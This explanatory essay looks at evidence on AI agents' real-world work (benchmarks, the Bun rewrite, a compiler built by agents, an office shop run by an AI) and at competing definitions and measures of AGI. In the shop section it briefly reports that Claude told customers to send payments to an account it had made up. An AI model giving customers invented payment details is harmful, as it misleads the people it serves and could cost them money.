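The scoring rules are similar, since both tests count work that is at least as good as a professional's. Longer projects could explain some of the gap. If a project has ten parts and a model does each one acceptably 74% of the time, all ten will be acceptable only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). But the center found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, so METR's pattern for programming does not hold across this mixture of work.

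The type of output better explains the agents' results. Even the first agents did some of the freelance work well, including logos, sound effects, reports and interactive charts. They did badly when they had to check and correct a moving image or 3D object. Brand and Burnham also think the early setup made the models look worse than they were, partly because agents had to use free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop.

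Each test also overrepresents some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which removed some of the work that models do best. GDPval contains many research and writing tasks, which suit models. Both tests exclude work that requires talking to clients or colleagues. Neither percentage is therefore the share of all jobs that AI can do.

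### Almost finishing a job

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can do office and personal tasks on a computer. One of its 108 tasks is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, and look up order details in email and bank records. A new email then changes what the claim should contain, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task.

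The evaluators check the final result at an average of 27 points. The partial score is the average share of the available credit that an agent earns. The full score is the percentage of tasks on which it passes every check. Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results with a partial score of 54.8% and a full score of 20.6%. On the tasks it did not finish, it therefore earned on average

(54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

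of the credit. The same model had scored 83.5% on an older version of the test, whose tasks take people about two minutes.

Opus 4.8 and the other agents could click, type and write code well enough. Their failures came more often from forgetting a condition, missing a message that arrived during the task, guessing instead of asking, or not checking the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

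Steel.dev tracks later results. Few of them are directly comparable, as the notes in the table show.

| Model | Who ran the test | Full score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | Not published | 72.6% |
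| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The relevant score depends on whether someone checks the result. An expense claim that is 90% right may save time for someone who checks and corrects it, but if nobody does, the accounts department will receive a wrong claim. For unsupervised work, the full score matters, and the best models still fail more than half of the tasks.

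The tasks may also be less realistic than the freelance projects, because a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning about unfamiliar professions from tutorials and by trying out the software. But a newer test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has similar results. The best system, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of its 122 tasks.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

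Companies' own projects can be much larger than benchmark tasks. Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had made Bun crash. The work took 11 days in May, and Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

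Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He decided to translate everything at once and to keep the program's structure. Before any coding, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into written rules. He then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the procedure instead of correcting the code by hand.

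He also had a test suite with about a million checks. It was written in TypeScript, a third language, so it worked equally well on the old and new versions of Bun. The agents therefore had an exact description of what the program should do and a quick way to check whether it did.

Within about two minutes of the start of the first full run, agents working on the same files began to interfere with each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split 64 agents into four groups. After about two days they had translated all the code, but none of it compiled, and fixing the compiler errors took roughly 12 more hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

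Other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They found mistakes that the Rust compiler had missed, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

The result was checked only by the tests, the reviewing agents and Sumner himself, not by anyone independent. But Anthropic has since used the new version in Claude Code, its programming agent, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison (2026), an outside developer, found evidence of the new version in his copy of Claude Code. That confirms that Anthropic relies on the translation, but not that it has fewer bugs than the original.

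No search engine could have returned a Rust version of Bun, because none existed. The project is strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge, well-defined job when someone organises and checks their work. It is weaker evidence that they can decide what to build, because the old code specified nearly everything the new code had to do.

### A compiler written from scratch

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a project with less to copy from. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, which turns C code into processor instructions. After about two weeks and nearly $20,000 in model fees, they had produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust that could build Linux, a very large operating system, for three families of processors.

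Carlini wrote the loop that kept the agents working and put much of his effort into the tests. He also gave them access to GCC, an established compiler, as a reference, which became essential when they tried to compile Linux. The agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having Claude's compiler handle a random selection of the files and GCC the rest, which was most of them. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different bugs.

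The compiler had serious limitations. It still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and even with optimisation on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with optimisation off. Late in development, new features often broke old ones. Most of the work was checked against existing test suites and real programs, and Carlini published the code so that others could examine it.

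The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up a solution. But their training data almost certainly included other C compilers, and university courses teach the standard design. Someone who believes that models recombine stored methods would therefore expect the agents to do well here. However, the agents also had to make about 100,000 lines of new code work together, and Carlini reported that earlier Claude models could barely produce a working compiler.

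### Running a small shop

A shop's bank balance shows fairly clearly how well it is run, even though there is no test suite to check the work. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and answered customers. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and did other physical work.

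Claude lost money and made mistakes that could have been avoided without specialised knowledge. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let employees talk it into discounts. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Anthropic published a second report in December 2025, after switching the shop's agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The agent now had a system for tracking customers and costs, and a procedure that made it check prices and delivery times before answering. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the procedure. It gave less credit to a second AI agent that acted as chief executive, because that agent approved most requests for lenient treatment. When The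 Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a games console.

These models are now several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a 2026 model would do. But the project tested whether an agent can deal with people who want to take advantage of it, which most benchmarks leave out. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers, because they knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed looking for its weaknesses.

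### Research questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a less clearly defined job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published, so the agents could not have seen the papers in training or found them online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

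The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach because they knew which answer they had found and which experiments had worked. But they understood the questions better than almost anyone, and a typical reviewer has much less time for each paper. The result fits with the other projects. Sumner and Carlini could tell their agents at every step whether the program worked, and in mathematics a proof checker can at least reject a wrong answer. Here the agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment was worth running.

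### What happens to users' output

If AI makes people much more productive, the effect should show in what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of the proposed changes to the company's code, and the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level.

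The number of people who reviewed changes grew by only half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes at the start, 11 had no human review. Those 100 later became 310, of which 32%, or 99, had no human review, nine times as many as at the start.

The company accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, even though the AI-written ones were larger. This is only weak evidence of equal quality, because the company was relying more on AI reviews and had begun to approve some changes automatically. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance.

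Counting changes also doesn't show whether customers got better software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Releases can lag behind coding even if all the new code is good. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the total falls to

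0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, which allows about 30% more releases. The same figures could also mean that much of the added code was of little use. The flat downloads fit that explanation, but people have only so much time to try new software, and more releases compete for it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that bears directly on whether a language model is more useful than a search engine. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed the whole series, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

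The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real advantage for either group. The language-model group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either. The trial also used models from mid-2025. But such models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, and they gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. The trial measured how much a model helps with manual work, so a model could be no better than search for that purpose and still be much better for writing software.

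### Showcases and slow adoption

Large projects such as Bun are hard to interpret without knowing how many others companies tried. If an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding on each of 20 ambitious projects, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A company that publishes only its best result will nearly always have an impressive one. That result can show that a task is possible, but not how often agents would succeed at similar tasks. The benchmarks are better for estimating that success rate because their designers choose the tasks before the models attempt them.

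Anthropic wrote the main accounts of the translation, the compiler and the shop, and it sells the model used in all three. But it also published the shop's failures in detail. Claims that outsiders can check, such as those about Carlini's published code, deserve more weight. Sumner's estimate of a year's work for a small team is harder to check, because no team did the job for comparison.

People who think AI is more capable than its economic effects suggest often blame organisations for the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. The review backlog that He and colleagues found is an example of this slow adjustment. A company can start using a coding agent in a day, but it takes longer to work out who is responsible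 for code that nobody has read.

This argument is a good reason to test ability directly, but it cannot account for poor results on those tests. In the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets a brief and returns a file, without a manager having to approve a purchase or an employee having to learn a new system. Evaluators still rejected about 84% of the best model's work in July. Even a company that had reorganised itself around that model would have needed people to do or repair most projects of this kind.

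## Measuring the distance to general intelligence

People who disagree about how far away AGI is are often using different definitions of it. A system that satisfies a client on only one freelance project in six may already be an AGI by one definition and far from it by another.

### Four definitions

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain and can work wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Shane Legg independently came up with the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition was less demanding and did not require a system to match people. The system had to understand and control itself to a reasonable degree, solve complex problems in various contexts, and learn to solve problems it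 did not know about when its makers built it. Today's models meet much of this definition.

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* (2026). The definition is unclear about whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. It also depends on prices, which fall for work that machines can do cheaply, so the work that remains valuable is increasingly work that machines can't do.

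In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system's breadth and performance separately. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one is at least as good as half of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one is better than everyone. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT an emerging AGI, although Krakauer reads the paper as denying language models any level of AGI. A competent AGI has to be competent at most cognitive tasks, but not necessarily all.

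Legg's minimal AGI has to do all the cognitive tasks that people typically can, so a system that fails at even one of them doesn't qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Suppose a system beats most skilled professionals at 80 of 100 kinds of mental task, does worse than an ordinary adult at the other 20, and carries nothing it learns into the next session.

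| Definition | Physical work | Is the system an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Not excluded | Depends on what the 80 kinds of task are worth |
| Levels of AGI ("competent") | Excluded | Probably |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Excluded | No |
| Well-educated adult | Excluded | No, it scores at most 90% |

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Most modern intelligence tests follow this theory. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, divided among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

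| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images, video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some fluency tasks |
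| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, perception, generation |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten speed tests |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The memory questions are easy for people. They include naming somebody the system met yesterday, summarizing the end of a draft novel it read the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on these questions and on adapting to feedback. The example for that skill is a card-sorting test in which the player is told only whether each choice was right and has to work out the rule.

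By this measure, GPT-5 fell short of a well-educated adult mainly in memory and the senses. Of the 43 points it lost, ten were for storing memories and at least 16 involved sight or sound: six for vision, four for hearing and speech, and six for working memory, where it lost no points on text. It lost only three points for on-the-spot reasoning.

The rise from 27% to 57% came partly from adding images and sound, which accounted for 12 of the 30 points. The GPT-4 that the group assessed could process neither. Reasoning added seven points and mathematics six.

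Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and they invite others to grade systems with the best tests available. This makes the score harder to inflate, because developers have no fixed set of questions to train a model on. But two careful graders could disagree by several points, especially where a whole skill is worth a single point, awarded in full or not at all.

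GPT-5 scored 57%, but a score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from having a degree. The score therefore doesn't measure how close GPT-5 was to an average graduate. If typical graduates scored 85%, for example, GPT-5 would have been 28 points behind them, although it was 43 points short of 100%. Burnell and colleagues criticize this and other earlier measures for lacking robust comparisons with people.

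The scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their 2025 figures. Newer models would very probably score higher, since they process images better and can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. If lasting memory is their only remaining gap, they would score 90%. The true figure is probably between 57% and 90%, a range too wide to estimate the remaining distance with much precision.

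### What an average hides

A total also depends on how one combines the parts. Suppose that a system scores 60% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, is

(9 × 60 + 0) ÷ 10 = 54%.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(60⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%.

A system that scores 54% on every ability gets 54% by both methods. The system with a missing ability also gets 54% by the arithmetic mean, but 0% by the geometric mean. However, the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If the missing ability rises from 0% to 1%, that system's geometric mean jumps from 0% to about 40%, while its arithmetic mean rises only from 54% to 54.1%.

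Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between them. He uses a family of averages,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p),

where the s values are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weak scores even more. Fourati's measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. He worked from an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%.

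| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. It is 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with the equivalent of 0.0001%. If he had used 0.1%, the mean would have been about 31%, and with 1% it would have been about 39%. No test of memory could distinguish 0.0001% from 0.1%, yet choosing 0.1% roughly doubles the geometric mean and changes the final score of 24%.

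Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because nothing shows that his measure and ARC-AGI-2 use the same scale, and their scores have since diverged. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and no lasting memory would get about 38% on his measure, but models with fixed weights have passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

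The best way to average depends on what the system is for. If a job uses every ability, one missing ability can ruin the work, so the geometric mean is a better measure. But a translator never needs to hum in time to a beat, one of the skills on the list, so a zero for that shouldn't reduce the whole score to zero.

The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares kinds of AGI definition, notes that the theory fixes the list of abilities but lets whoever applies it decide how to weight and combine them. GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 63% if memory storage were left out, and fall to 44% if memory storage made up 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally.

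Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They call equal weights one reasonable choice among several, warn that a system scoring 90% with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. The ten scores are more useful than the total because they show specific weaknesses. For example, someone who wants an assistant for a year-long project learns more from the zero for long-term memory than from the overall 57%.

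### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris of Google DeepMind, also divide intelligence into ten parts but choose different ones. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition covers a system's knowledge of its own thinking, for instance whether it can tell that it doesn't know an answer. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several basic faculties.

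Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list and want it measured separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. If the Hendrycks definition also left out speed, which is worth ten of its 100 points, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60%.

The larger change is in how systems are compared with people. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system. The system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. The questions should be private to prevent contamination, and an independent party should check the tasks and results.

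They say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but few people are above the median in everything. If the faculties were independent, the share would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one person in 1,000. People's mental abilities are correlated, though. If every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, close to the usual figure for human tests, then under standard assumptions the share is

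1 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 9%.

By the same calculation, only about 9% of people are below the median in all ten faculties. If a system were exactly at the median in every faculty, the other 91% or so would each be better than it in at least one. Most people would also fail a standard that required at least median ability in every faculty.

The paper doesn't score any real system. Its three profiles are invented examples, and it says that existing tests are too few or too public to fill in a real one. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in a blog post with almost the same title, announced a $200,000 contest for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They planned to name the winners on 1 June. Even good tests would measure the distance to AGI only after both the models and a large sample of people had taken them.

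The two frameworks also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues would assess the whole system with its built-in tools, since customers use it that way. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long prompts as workarounds that hide a missing ability. An assistant that looks up last month's conversation in a file might therefore score well on memory under the first framework and badly under the second.

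### Tests meant to settle the matter

Some researchers would rather have a single test that a system clearly passes or fails. Legg's is a search for weak points by teams with full access to the system. If testers chose ordinary tasks at random and the system passed 3,000 in a row, they could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, because

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Testers who can see how the system works should find failures more often than they would by chance, because they can target its likely weaknesses. No laboratory appears to have held a formal hunt of this kind. There is little need for one yet, since testers can find ordinary tasks that current systems fail without months of searching. For example, a current model would fail if it were taught an office job in March and asked to continue it in April without notes.

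At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's. At those odds, Brundage would expect to break even only if he thought his chance of winning was

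20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91%.

Two tasks require a system to understand a new film and a new novel, including plot twists and the characters' motives. Two more require it to write short biographies without invented facts and legal briefs without invented cases. It must also learn almost any new video game within hours, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn published proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

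Only seven of the tasks are below prize level, so eight passes must include at least one at that level. This partly supports Forrester's complaint that parts of the list look more like superintelligence. A system that did only the seven more ordinary tasks would be extraordinarily capable, but that would not be enough to win the bet. But Marcus took the tasks from two essays, one about AGI and the other about matching leading humans, so the list was not originally a definition of AGI alone.

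In 2025 Marcus forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, as *2025 in AI predictions* records. When Astra came out in September 2026, he wrote in a post that gleem quoted that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he made that estimate before the Riemann proof. November's results strengthen the case that AI can do the proof-checking task, though that task covers arbitrary proofs from the literature. The bet's judges have until the end of 2027.

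Hassabis has suggested a harder test, sometimes called the Einstein test. A developer would train a model only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The answer could not be in the training data, and physicists would recognise it at once. Few tests offer both advantages, because nobody yet knows whether a new theory, like the one in the gravity preprint, is right.

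The test would be difficult to run. The developer would have to train a new model from scratch, on far less text than today's models use. A single modern preface in a scanned book could leak the answer. A failure might only mean that the model was trained on too little text, and nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed as well. No one seems to have tried the test with a system comparable to today's best. A pass would be remarkable evidence of originality, but little evidence that the system could do routine work such as bookkeeping.

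*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, proposes a test closer to ordinary employment. In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of computer-based work, such as training to answer calls at a call centre and then taking them, and gives feedback. The system passes if it does as well as a skilled person. Developers can't prepare for the job because the judge invents it, and the feedback makes learning on the job part of the test. However, a few days may be too short to show that a system lacks lasting memory if the whole record still fits in the prompt.

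### What the AGI Society found

In September 2026 the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposals for measuring general intelligence, some of them decades old. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It also found that published results cover several of the proposed dimensions, but that Astra has not been directly evaluated on others.

The direct results are nearly all benchmark scores. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's conversation test and for the Lovelace test, which a system passes by creating something that its designers cannot account for. Neural networks may pass the Lovelace test too easily, since their designers can't fully account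 for even their routine answers.

The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra; Astra only helped to formalize and check it. If one model finds a proof and another works well in an office, it does not follow that either can do both.

### Where physical skill counts

Several tests on the society's list require a machine to have a body. In the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine has to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. A language model without a body would fail this test even if it could describe every step.

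Most recent definitions leave such skills out. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The theory of human intelligence behind their list is broader, with 16 abilities that include touch, smell and the control of movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. The boundary between mental and physical skills is also hard to apply consistently. The group's tests include moving a mouse pointer quickly and working out what path a zip should follow round a suitcase, but not physically closing the suitcase.

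Burnell and colleagues count movement as a form of generation, alongside speech and text, so clumsiness could lower a robot's generation score. Hassabis also wants physical skill. Whether OpenAI's definition requires it depends on what counts as work. If desk work made up 45% of all economically valuable work, a system without robots could outperform people at every desk job and still fall short of the "most" that the definition requires.

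### Standards that move in both directions

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard as systems improve, and they are partly right. In the book that popularized the term, AGI required only broad problem solving, learning and some self-control, while Hassabis now asks for the collective achievements of the human mind. Few people still treat a good result in Turing's test as decisive.

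Standards for AGI have dropped too. HotNews reports that in 2023 Huang described AGI as software that could do reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence, and expected it within five years. By March 2026 his example was an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth $1 billion. According to Diario TI, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era at Astra's launch but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered defining AGI as a system that could earn $100 billion in profit, but object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

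Raising a standard can be fair. When a program wins at chess but can't do much else, people learn that chess was a poorer test of general intelligence than they had thought, and it makes sense to look for a better one. People can fairly complain, though, when someone changes the standard after seeing the result and presents it as the old one. The bet avoids that problem by fixing its tasks and judges in advance, even if the tasks are a strange mixture. A theory of human abilities also provides some protection, because AI researchers can't rewrite it whenever a model does better than they expected.

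### Do human categories fit machines?

That theory comes from people's test scores, which are meaningful partly because human abilities tend to go together. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that IQ tests often predict people's success at school and work in high-income countries, but that AI's abilities don't go together in the same way. A person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory for other things, but GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and none with sounds.

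Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. Scoring a system against a list of human faculties credits it only for speed if it can read a thousand pages in a minute, and may penalize it for lacking a faculty it doesn't need. These are good reasons not to treat a low total score as a lack of intelligence. They matter less when judging whether a system can replace a person in a job, because the job was designed around what people can do.

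The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning about new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the word "general". Any finite test can miss something, but some tests are more informative than others. A system that passed Ng's test in 50 unrelated jobs would have a much better claim to general intelligence than one that had passed an exam.

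### Whether the threshold matters

In their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it matters little when a system crosses the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI). No obvious event marks a model's move from 99% to 100% of some definition of AGI, whereas a nuclear explosion shows at once that a country has the bomb. The model's economic effects depend on how companies and governments adopt it, which takes years, and no particular level of capability produces those effects suddenly.

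This argument seems right for a threshold on an average score. A model that improves from 94% to 96% on the Hendrycks scale might have become better at judging music, which would change very few jobs. The argument is weaker for particular abilities. If a model gained lasting memory, its score would rise by at most ten points, but an employer could then train it once and keep the benefit.

Hendrycks and colleagues list other thresholds that a system might cross before or after AGI, including the ability to engineer a pandemic virus, to carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or banks, and to do all AI research and development without people. A system could do any of these and still score zero for remembering what its user said yesterday.
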